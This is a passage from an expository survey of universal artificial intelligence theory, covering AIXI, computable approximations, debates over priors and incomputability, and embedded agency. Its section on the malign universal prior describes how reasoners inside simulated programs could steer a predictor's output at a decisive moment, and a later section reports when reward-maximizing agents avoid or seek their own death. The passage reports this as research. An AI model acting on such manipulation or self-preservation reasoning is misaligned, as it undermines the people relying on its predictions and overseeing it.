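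Hutter therefore proved weaker properties. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This rules out few agents, since an agent qualifies if every rival does worse in some environment, however odd. Kim and Lee report a stronger theorem of Hutter's for restricted classes of environments. If any policy eventually performs as well as possible in every environment of a class, AIXI with a mixture over that class does so too. For the class formed by the two doors, even this theorem is of little use for judging the first choice, because it covers only performance after that choice.

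AIXI can also stop exploring too soon. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that the gap between its value and the best possible value will eventually stay below any given threshold smaller than 1/4. Values here run from 0 to 1. Roughly, an agent that has settled on L may not notice when R begins to give reward.

### A measure of intelligence

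In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a score for any agent. They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The formula is meant to formalize the idea that an intelligent agent does well in a wide range of environments.

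By construction, no agent has a higher average score across environments than AIXI on the same universal machine, but another agent can do better in a particular environment. If the two lever worlds were the only environments and the agent had five steps, the policy that tries R first would have the highest average score. But in world A, which has four-fifths of the weight, that policy earns 2.0, while the policy that always pulls L earns 2.5.

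*From AGI to ASI* raises the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, and answers that any narrower class would require further assumptions. The objection seems stronger than the answer, because people who build a system know a good deal about the world where it will work, and a measure that leaves this out may produce a ranking they can't use. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because it contains Kolmogorov complexity.

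### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers every program of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts an estimate only if it can prove that the estimate is not too high, then follows the program with the highest accepted estimate. Hutter describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on length and time. However, AIXItl rejects even a program that performs well if it has no proof for that program's estimate.

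The computation takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per action. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, there are more than 10^30 programs. A machine that ran 10^18 of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

Veness and colleagues wrote the first version that an ordinary computer could use. It replaces both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation. For learning, it considers only hypotheses that predict the next bit from the last few bits, using counts of what followed them before, instead of considering all programs. The earlier agent, which kept separate counts for the bits after a 0 and the bits after a 1, used a simple hypothesis of this kind. There are 458,330 ways to build such a hypothesis from the last five bits, but context tree weighting averages over all of them quickly, giving more weight to the simpler ones. The agent used the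 last 32 to 96 bits.

The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of adding them all up. In a version of the arcade game Pacman with four actions and 65,536 possible observations, the next four steps can go in about 5 × 10^21 ways. The agent simulates a few hundred of them. In each simulation, it picks actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with some preference for those it has rarely tried, and draws the percepts from its learned model. It then takes the action with the best average result. Given enough samples, these averages approach the values that the full calculation would give for the same model.

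In the journal version of *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door to the gold gives 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives −100. In Extended Tiger, the gold gives 30, but the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before it opens a door. The table gives the average reward per step on eight of the problems. The last column is for a simpler planner that compares only the possible first actions and picks the later actions in each simulated future at random.

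| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze in one dimension | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
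| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible, and the agent matched or beat two other general-purpose learners on every problem where they were compared. The simpler planner did almost as well except on Extended Tiger, so most of these games test learning more than planning. The ninth problem was Pacman, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

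The agent could plan only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most experiments to show a benefit, so it did not explore as the theory predicts. Veness and colleagues instead made it act at random much of the time in training. On tic-tac-toe and Pacman, almost all its actions were random at first. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because its hypotheses depend on only a limited number of recent bits.

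The work showed that one agent, with no knowledge of the rules, could learn several different games. In 2012 Hutter called it a practical breakthrough, but it is now mainly of historical interest. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, acknowledges that finding practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive" and that modern AI did not develop mainly from this theory.

### A universal agent without a world model

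AIXI and the approximation by Veness and colleagues both learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Kim and Lee showed that a universal agent doesn't need such a model. Their agent, AIQI, uses universal induction to predict the return from each available action, without predicting observations or simulating the future. The return is the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random.

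Learning is harder because the agent doesn't know an action's return right away. If returns cover 50 steps, the return from the latest action depends on rewards that have not arrived yet. AIQI therefore adds past returns to its history only at intervals of at least 50 steps, and uses a separate predictor for each position in the interval.

Kim and Lee proved that, for any chosen margin, a suitably adjusted AIQI eventually stays within that margin of the best value still possible from its current position, with probability 1. AIXI has no such guarantee. The random actions are essential to the proof, but they can be rare. If each reward counts for 0.9 of the one before it and the margin is 0.1, a rate of one random action in a thousand is low enough. The guarantee does not rule out irreversible mistakes. An agent that has gone through the wrong door counts as optimal, because nothing it could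 do now would earn more.

AIQI also needs a stronger form of realizability. Its returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions, so its hypothesis class must contain a correct description of an agent that uses that same class. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with reflective oracles, a mathematical device for agents that predict themselves.

AIQI's lack of a model matters when the record comes from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee construct a task that gives a reward of 1 if the player presses button 1 at every step, 0 if the player starts with button 1 but later presses another, and a small fixed reward, say 0.3, if the player starts with any other button. Suppose the record comes from a player who, after starting with button 1, completes the sequence only 15% of the time. The average reward for starting with button 1 is then 0.15, so AIQI chooses another button.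 An agent with a model could work out from the same record that pressing button 1 every time gives a reward of 1.

On three of the older test problems (rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid), a computable version of AIQI earned more reward than the agent of Veness and colleagues for the same computing time, because it doesn't have to search. Kim and Lee put the older agent at a disadvantage on the grid by allowing it only 40 imagined futures per action to save time. They note that it can reach optimal play with far more computation.

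### Imitation in place of reward

Ortega proposes to drop reward maximization as the definition of purposeful behaviour. Each hypothesis in his mixture is a program that generates a whole interaction, including the actions. The agent updates the weights of these programs from its observations alone, for the reason given above. It then samples its next action from the mixture's prediction of that action. The observations can include rewards, instructions or demonstrations, but rewards have no special status.

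The guarantee concerns how well the agent imitates the world's answers. Suppose there is an endless series of questions, and a coin flip decides whether each answer comes from the world or the agent. The agent's target is the answer the world would have given. If a program with prior weight w describes the world and the coin is fair, the expected divergence between the agent's answers and the target totals at most ln(1/w) over the whole future. When each question has one right answer, this also limits the expected number of mistakes. For a world with weight 2^−20, the limit is about 14. If the agent has to answer nine times out of ten, the limit rises to about 125, because the agent sees fewer examples for each answer it gives.

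The theorem requires that the coin does not depend on the answer and that the agent cannot tell beforehand whose turn it will be. Otherwise the answers it has seen may be unrepresentative of those it has to give. The teacher must also keep giving demonstrations indefinitely. Ortega states that the results do not guarantee high reward or safety, since an agent that perfectly imitates a careless teacher will also be careless.

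Untried actions cause trouble here too. Two programs may make the same predictions about everything the agent has observed and still select different actions, and only an action whose outcome they predict differently can distinguish them. AIXI would calculate whether such a test was worthwhile. Ortega's agent does not make this calculation, so it pulls the right lever only if some program it considers plausible would pull it.

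## The dispute over the choice of machine and incomputability, from 2007

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI both depend on a choice of universal machine and on calculations that no computer can finish. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argued that the theory is still worthwhile because it solves problems about evidence that had troubled Bayesian philosophers for decades. Critics have since asked how much of that success remains once someone chooses a machine and approximates the calculations.

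### Why anyone can believe that all ravens are black

Ornithologists have seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens, yet most people strongly believe that every raven is black. Laplace's model, which treats ravens as random draws from a population with an unknown fraction θ of black ones, cannot reproduce this belief. It spreads the prior evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1, so the single value θ = 1 (the law that all ravens are black) starts at probability zero and stays there.

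The model supports weaker claims. After n observed ravens, all black, the probability that at least a fraction 1 − ε of ravens are black is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). Three hundred black ravens therefore give a 95% probability that at least 99% of ravens are black. The probability that all ravens are black remains zero. Assuming a finite population barely helps. If exactly a million ravens exist, observing a thousand black ones raises the probability that all are black to only 0.1%, and observing half a million raises it to one half.

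One remedy is to give half of the prior to θ = 1 and spread the other half evenly as before. The law assigns probability 1 to a run of n black ravens, while the even spread assigns it 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule,

P(all ravens are black | n black ravens) = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

A hundred black ravens now make the law 99% probable. The chance that the next raven is not black falls to 1/10,404, compared with 1/102 under Laplace's rule. If a white raven appears, the law's probability falls to zero and the agent continues with Laplace's rule.

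Values other than θ = 1 are also special. A fair coin has θ = 1/2, and a fair die shows a six with probability θ = 1/6. Hutter extends this reasoning to give every θ that a program can calculate a positive prior, with larger priors for simpler values.

The full universal prior M also does not require ravens to be random draws. M(1ⁿ), the probability of n black ravens in a row, falls as n grows, but it never falls below the total weight of the programs that print 1s forever. The rest of M(1ⁿ) comes from programs that will later print a 0 or stop printing. That part shrinks towards zero, so the probability that every future raven is black approaches 1.

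After n black ravens, however, M assigns a non-black one a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The probability is therefore higher when n has a short description. If 2^20 takes 10 bits to describe and a typical number of that size takes 25, M assigns an exception about 33,000 times as much probability after 2^20 ravens as after a typical number nearby. Hutter defends this odd behaviour by pointing out that unusual things do happen at round numbers, such as the software failures that people feared on 1 January 2000. The spikes in probability also have a finite sum, and they become less sharp if nobody knows exactly when the counting started.

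Hutter also applies the prior to the problem of old evidence, which is how a Bayesian should add a theory invented after the evidence came in, and whether that evidence can still support it. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Under the universal prior, every computable theory has its weight from the beginning, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A theory tailored to the data must contain much of the data in its program, which makes the program longer and lowers the theory's weight.

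These advantages over the continuous priors hold only up to constants that depend on the choice of machine. Hutter lists this dependence among the theory's remaining problems, along with incomputability and predictions from short records.

### Odd machines and short records

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a record of ten zeros. In most programming languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but someone can design a universal machine on which it is longer. The predictions below assume that these are the only two programs and use made-up lengths.

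| Machine | Zeros forever | Ten zeros, then ones | Probability that bit 11 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 bits | 20 bits | 1,024/1,025 |
| Odd | 20 bits | 10 bits | 1/1,025 |

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems a simpler law than "all emeralds are grue" only to people whose language has a short word for green.

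Hutter answers that in practice nobody predicts from ten bits. A scientist can put everything already known in front of the new data, or supply it to the machine as an extra input, and the combined record is long enough to make the choice among reasonable machines matter much less. This corrects a machine's odd predictions about matters science has already settled. But it doesn't correct a machine on which "green until 2050, then blue" has a short program, because that hypothesis agrees with all existing knowledge. Hutter's answer therefore depends on the machine being reasonable, and the theory doesn't define "reasonable".

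Attempts to define a neutral choice of machine have failed so far. Markus Müller considered the probability that one universal machine imitates another when a random string supplies the interpreter, and looked for a stable distribution over machines based on these probabilities. No such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but this still requires choosing the reference machine.

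### Dogmatic priors

A bad choice of machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such limit.

Their construction starts from any computable policy, for example "always pull the left lever", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, this environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell, and they call the resulting prior dogmatic. The new mixture is

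ξ′ = ½ × (punishing environment) + (ε/2) × ξ.

While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and ξ give every percept the same probability. Observations therefore can't shift weight between them, and the agent's belief in the punishment stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99% when ε = 0.01.

Let values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward at every step. Disobeying has value 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so its average value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects a value above ε from the policy. In the earlier two-lever example, the left lever always gave a reward of 0.5, and AIXI tried the right one if it had more than four steps left. With this dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, AIXI estimates the value of trying the right lever at less than 0.01, so it never does, even if that lever would give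 a reward of 1 every time.

The dogmatic machine is close to the ordinary one by the usual measure, the length of the interpreter each needs to imitate the other. Leike and Hutter calculate that a prefix of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, makes the dogmatic machine imitate the ordinary one. For ε = 0.01 this is seven bits. The interpreter that makes the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one has to describe the policy, ε and the ordinary machine, but it may also be short. A rule that accepts only machines with short interpreters might therefore fail to exclude the dogmatic machine.

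Even prediction can fail when the predictor is an agent that earns rewards. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI will follow that policy and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. A version of AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because possible later losses don't affect its choices.

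Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Every scrambling is equally probable, so the percepts do not depend on what the agent does, and all policies look equally good. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

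These results undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the policy's next action and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse there. A program can describe this environment even if the policy is incomputable, because the program needs only one finite history and one action.

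The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter based on AIXI depends just as heavily on the choice of machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another machine. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because AIXI is the best agent only on its own machine.

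They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and they note that extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, sometimes acts to gain information rather than reward. Its average shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero on every universal machine. But to achieve this, it takes actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter. For an agent that cannot undo its mistakes, such exploration may be worse than dogmatism. The dogmatic prior does no lasting harm in worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Hutter had proved that a Bayesian agent for this class of worlds approaches the best possible value.

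### How incomputable the predictor is

Solomonoff's prior M is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach its values from below. Predictions made with M are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates of them converge to the correct values, but each new estimate may be worse than the last. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this to an algorithm that a user can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. They worked out the exact level of computability for several versions of the prior.

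| Version of the prior | Probability of a whole string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| M, normalized to add up to one | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable on some machines | not limit-computable on some machines |

In each limit-computable case, they proved that the quantity is not lower semicomputable. For the predictions of M, Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates of the probability that the next bit is 1. Then a computer could build the following sequence:

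1. Consider the records 1, 11, 111 and so on, and keep improving the estimates for all of them in turn.
2. Stop when an estimate for some record rises above 1/2. This must happen, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor therefore learns it.
3. Write that run of 1s, followed by a 0.
4. Repeat the search with further runs of 1s added to the record so far, and write another 0 when an estimate rises above 1/2.

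Each search ends because the record so far followed by endless 1s is also computable. The whole sequence is therefore computable, and the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 before each of the infinitely many 0s, so no such program exists.

Putnam's original construction fails against rising estimates, but Sterkenburg's works because it needs only proof that a probability is above 1/2.

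Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal theory must be at least limit-computable to be useful. Sterkenburg doubts that this is enough. To make a prediction by a deadline, someone has to stop improving the estimates. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If the rule is incomputable, nobody can follow it. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods doesn't help either, since a version of Putnam's proof shows that no limit-computable predictor can match all the others.

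### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the theory answer objections to the choice of machine by saying that the predictions of all universal priors converge with probability 1. They answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth, a philosopher, argues that nobody can give both replies at once, because the approximations need not converge.

Any usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, so by Putnam's construction it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The convergence theorem for two priors then does not apply, because it requires them to agree about which events have probability zero.

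Two agents who see the same data can come to disagree almost completely. For example, one agent may be certain that the data come from a fair coin, while another gives half of its prior to a fair coin and half to endless zeros. After ten zeros, the second agent gives another zero a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it 1/2. As the zeros continue, the second becomes almost certain that they will never end, but the first always gives this probability zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers such cases. If one prior gives positive probability to an event and another gives it zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors approaching the greatest possible disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

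One solution would be to allow only approximations that rule out the same events. For example, everyone could use mixtures that cover all programs within a certain time limit. Neth replies that this assumes in advance that the world contains no patterns outside the limit, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The reply is correct, and an agent that accepts the restriction can no longer claim to have a universal method. But the restriction seems acceptable for an agent with limited computing power, which could not use a slower program anyway.

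Neth also considers the defence that an agent's real prior is the incomputable one and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. He doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, because such an agent can represent and act on only computable probabilities.

### Dominance and simplicity

Sterkenburg argues that the theory succeeds because of dominance, not because of Ockham's razor, as popular accounts claim. Dominance means that there is a positive constant w such that M(x) is at least w times the probability the true source gives to x. The convergence theorem needs only this property, so shorter programs don't have to have larger weights. If a 20-bit and a 30-bit program swapped weights, the predictor would still learn every computable source, though with different error bounds for the sources those two programs describe.

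Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem about how to define the class of universal priors. In the usual definition, a universal machine receives fair coin flips as input, so each program of n bits has weight 2^−n. Using biased coin flips yields the same class of priors, but the weight of a program then no longer depends only on its length. If 1 has probability 0.9, for example, the four-bit input 1111 has probability 0.66 and the four-bit input 0000 has probability 0.0001. The preference for short programs therefore depends on which definition of the priors is used.

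Hutter's 2007 paper contains a partial answer. If a short program can calculate some other set of weights, no hypothesis has a much larger weight in that set than under the universal prior. If the program is 30 bits long, the weight is larger by a factor of at most about 2^30, which adds at most 30 bits to the total loss, apart from a constant. Weighting by simplicity is therefore a safe way to spread belief over everything a program can express. However, this gives no reason to think that the world is simple, and most people want such a reason from Ockham's razor.

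Bennett's *The Wrong Razor* (2026) criticises the use of description length itself. It shows that, for any finite list of hypotheses, every prior without zeros is within a factor of two of one that favours short descriptions in some code. Each hypothesis with prior w can have a code word of log₂(1/w) bits, rounded up. For example, a prior of 0.3 gives a two-bit code word, which has weight 0.25. The code words are long enough to be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. So "prefer the shorter description" doesn't exclude any of these priors until someone has fixed the code.

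Bennett has shown that length alone cannot justify a prior, but the proposed replacement rule also needs assumptions. The rule is to prefer the weakest correct description, roughly the one that fits the evidence while ruling out as little else as possible. It is optimal if the requirements an agent has not yet met are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability. This assumption about the future is related to the one that kept Carnap's methods from learning alternation. Part of the result also assumes a fixed representation.

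Sterkenburg objects to approximation as a goal on similar grounds. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation, so the goal gives researchers little guidance beyond considering as many hypotheses as possible. He draws the same conclusion about attempts to explain the success of neural networks by Solomonoff induction.

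### A mixture of the computable measures alone

Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor should use Solomonoff's. A mixture of all the computable probability measures would learn the same computable sources, its probabilities would add up to one, and its hypotheses would be easier to interpret. The usual argument for Solomonoff's M was that this mixture seemed even less computable, because no program can list the machines that never stall while computing a probability measure. Hutter and Muchnik (2004) studied such a mixture and conjectured that it was not limit-computable.

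In August 2026, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, constructed one that is. Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, repairs the faulty machines instead of trying to remove them. It treats every Turing machine as if it calculated the probabilities of strings, and turns it into a probability measure as follows:

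1. Run the machine for a limited number of steps on a list of questions, each asking for the probability of some string to a certain precision. Each answer is an interval.
2. Check that the intervals for each string keep shrinking and that the answers are consistent. For example, the probabilities of 00 and 01 must be able to add up to the probability of 0.
3. Stop at the first question that the machine fails to answer in time or answers inconsistently.
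4. Use a fixed rule to choose a probability measure that fits the answers collected up to that point.
5. Start again with a higher limit on the number of steps.

If the machine computes a probability measure, its answers eventually determine that measure, so the repair changes nothing. Otherwise the machine fails at some question, and only finitely many answers count. Suppose it answers that the probability of 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and then runs forever without answering again. The fixed rule gives as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order. It therefore produces a computable measure that assigns 0.7 to an endless run of zeros and 0.3 to a 1 followed by endless zeros.

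The machines on the list thus all end up as computable measures, and together they include every computable measure. Their weighted average is limit-computable because a computer can run the repairs side by side and keep updating the average, although nobody can know at a given moment which machines will still fail.

The total loss of Wyeth's mixture, like that of M, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, and its predictions are exactly as hard to compute as M's. Unlike M, it is a proper probability measure, so using it would remove from AIXI's theory the awkward possibility that the percepts end. On some infinite sequences, however, the difference between the total losses of Wyeth's mixture and M grows without limit, so the two are not interchangeable. Hutter and Muchnik had proved that their own mixture converges on every sequence that is random under the true source,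 whereas some versions of M do not. Wyeth expects a modified algorithm to cover Hutter and Muchnik's mixture as well.

The result answers Sterkenburg's question in favour of the simpler mixture, or at least removes the main reason for preferring M. It does not resolve Neth's dilemma, because someone still has to choose the weights, and anyone who stops the algorithm at a computable point gets a predictor that Putnam's construction defeats.

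### Reasoners inside the programs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in 2016. The universal prior includes every program, and some of them may contain intelligent beings with an interest in what the prior predicts. Xu (2020) states the argument more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

A few simple rules can describe a whole universe. In the Game of Life, for instance, short rules determine which squares of a grid are filled at the next step, and they produce very complicated patterns. Some short programs might therefore simulate universes in which life evolves and begins to reason. The beings in such a universe might work out that people elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then write a string of bits at some conspicuous place in their universe, where a short program would find and print it. If the string matched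 the data those people had seen so far, the program would keep its weight in their mixture. The string could then differ from the true data at a decisive moment, in whatever way suited its writers.

The relative weight of the two programs depends on their lengths. The program that simulates our universe has to describe its laws and then locate the sensor that produces the data, and locating the sensor may take most of the bits. The reasoners in the other universe can work out which data matter, because they know that someone is feeding those data to a universal prior. They can also write their string where a program can locate it with the fewest bits. As an invented example, suppose the laws take 200 bits in either universe, locating the sensor takes another 300, and locating the reasoners' string takes another 250. The program that simulates the reasoners' universe would then have 2^50 times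 the weight of the other (about a million billion). Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged as long as both programs fit the data.

The bounds on total error still hold, but they do not limit when errors occur, and one wrong prediction may cause serious harm if people base an irreversible decision on it.

No one has calculated these lengths, and intuition about them is unreliable. One objection is that the reasoners are guessing which place in their universe a program will read, and their guesses can be no better than the prior's own probabilities. Defenders reply that the reasoners could at least choose a place at random, and would try something else only if they expected it to work better. They could also aim at many users of the prior at once. Even so, all this may add up to less weight than the honest program has.

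*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the difficulty that the prior is incomputable. Beings inside a program can do only what a program can do, so they cannot calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because many problems have both slow and fast algorithms, and that the beings need only a faster way to predict than the one that contains them. This seems right for the approximations that people might actually use, but the implications for the exact prior are less clear.

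Wyeth used to think that the argument did not describe an attack, because if the best available reasoning gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, a person should take that possibility seriously too. Wyeth partly withdraws this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers possible repairs. One is to let the predictor take into account that it is a predictor receiving this particular data, which would give it the same advantage as the reasoners. But if distant civilizations build many copies of the predictor and feed them the same opening data, most predictors receiving that data will be copies, and the original should expect to be a copy too. The civilizations could even use real planets instead of simulations. Giving more weight to predictors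 whose decisions have larger effects would favour the original, but someone would have to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter.

A commenter on the essay suggests that an agent with the right goals would do this weighting by itself, since its choices matter most if it is the original. But it might have to learn those goals by predicting a human teacher, and the simulators could distort those predictions as well.

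Another repair is to penalize programs that take a long time to run, since simulating a whole universe takes a lot of computation. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because a program could reason about the simulators without running their universe. A commenter on the essay asks how such a program could determine what the simulators had written without simulating them.

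## An agent inside the world it predicts, from 2012

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI stand outside the worlds they learn about. The environment sends percepts, AIXI sends actions, and nothing else passes between them. No event in the environment can slow down, damage or rewrite the calculation that picks the next action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game.

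Solomonoff induction and AIXI are also larger than the worlds they predict. The universal mixture contains every program, and the theory assumes that one of these programs is the true environment, so the predictor contains a complete copy of the world.

A robot or a person has neither advantage. Each is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it predicts and acts on. Its brain or computer obeys the same physics as everything else and is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes it. Starting in 2012, several researchers tried to define good prediction and good action for such an agent.

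### An agent that the environment computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring gave the first formal definition of intelligence for a fully embedded agent. They moved the agent into the environment in two stages.

In the first stage, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, but an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At every step the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. No agent can then do as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1.

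In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The agent is now a set of bits that the environment processes like any others. Let π₁ be the bits that the designers write at the start, and πₜ the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step t. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The sum runs over every possible πₜ, and ρ (rho) is the probability of each. The utility u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value.

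The only maximum here is over π₁, whereas AIXI's equation takes one before every action. The designers choose π₁ once, and the environment computes everything that follows, including any later decisions by the agent.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that fill and empty by simple rules. The designers choose the starting state of one square block of cells, 100 by 100 if l is 10,000. A small pattern in the block is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best π₁ keeps the heart alive longest on average, and it may need sophisticated ways to detect and avoid gliders. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may disappear.

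This definition covers damage, death and limited computing time without any special rules. It also avoids the question of whether an agent should model itself, since the best π₁ will model itself as much as is useful. But the definition depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ because it stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter think the definition captures all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

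### The anvil problem

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argued that Solomonoff induction is the wrong foundation for artificial intelligence, even with unlimited computing power. He objected that the theory is Cartesian, meaning that it places the mind outside the physical world, as the philosopher René Descartes did.

The usual example is a robot whose head contains the computer that runs AIXI. AIXI picks up an anvil and drops it on the robot's head to see what happens. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes actions as given and returns percepts, so none describes the anvil destroying the calculation that chooses the actions. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, even if AIXI pointed a sensor at its own memory chips and learned to predict the readings perfectly, it would still be confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories.

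AIXI also cannot learn that it exists, in the sense of raising the probability of a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment in its mixture. The mixture therefore assigns zero probability to any world that includes AIXI, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* notes that the mixture includes programs that stop printing, so AIXI accounts for histories that end. Some versions of the argument therefore go too far when they add that AIXI has no concept of its own death.

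In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the amount by which AIXI's semimeasure falls short of one as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that a reward-maximizing agent treats death the same as a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever.

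Whether the agent avoids or seeks death therefore depends on the range of the rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can earn 0.5 on each of five remaining steps. Staying alive is worth 2.5 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −2.5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. If the probabilities added up to one, subtracting the same number from every reward would not change the agent's choices.

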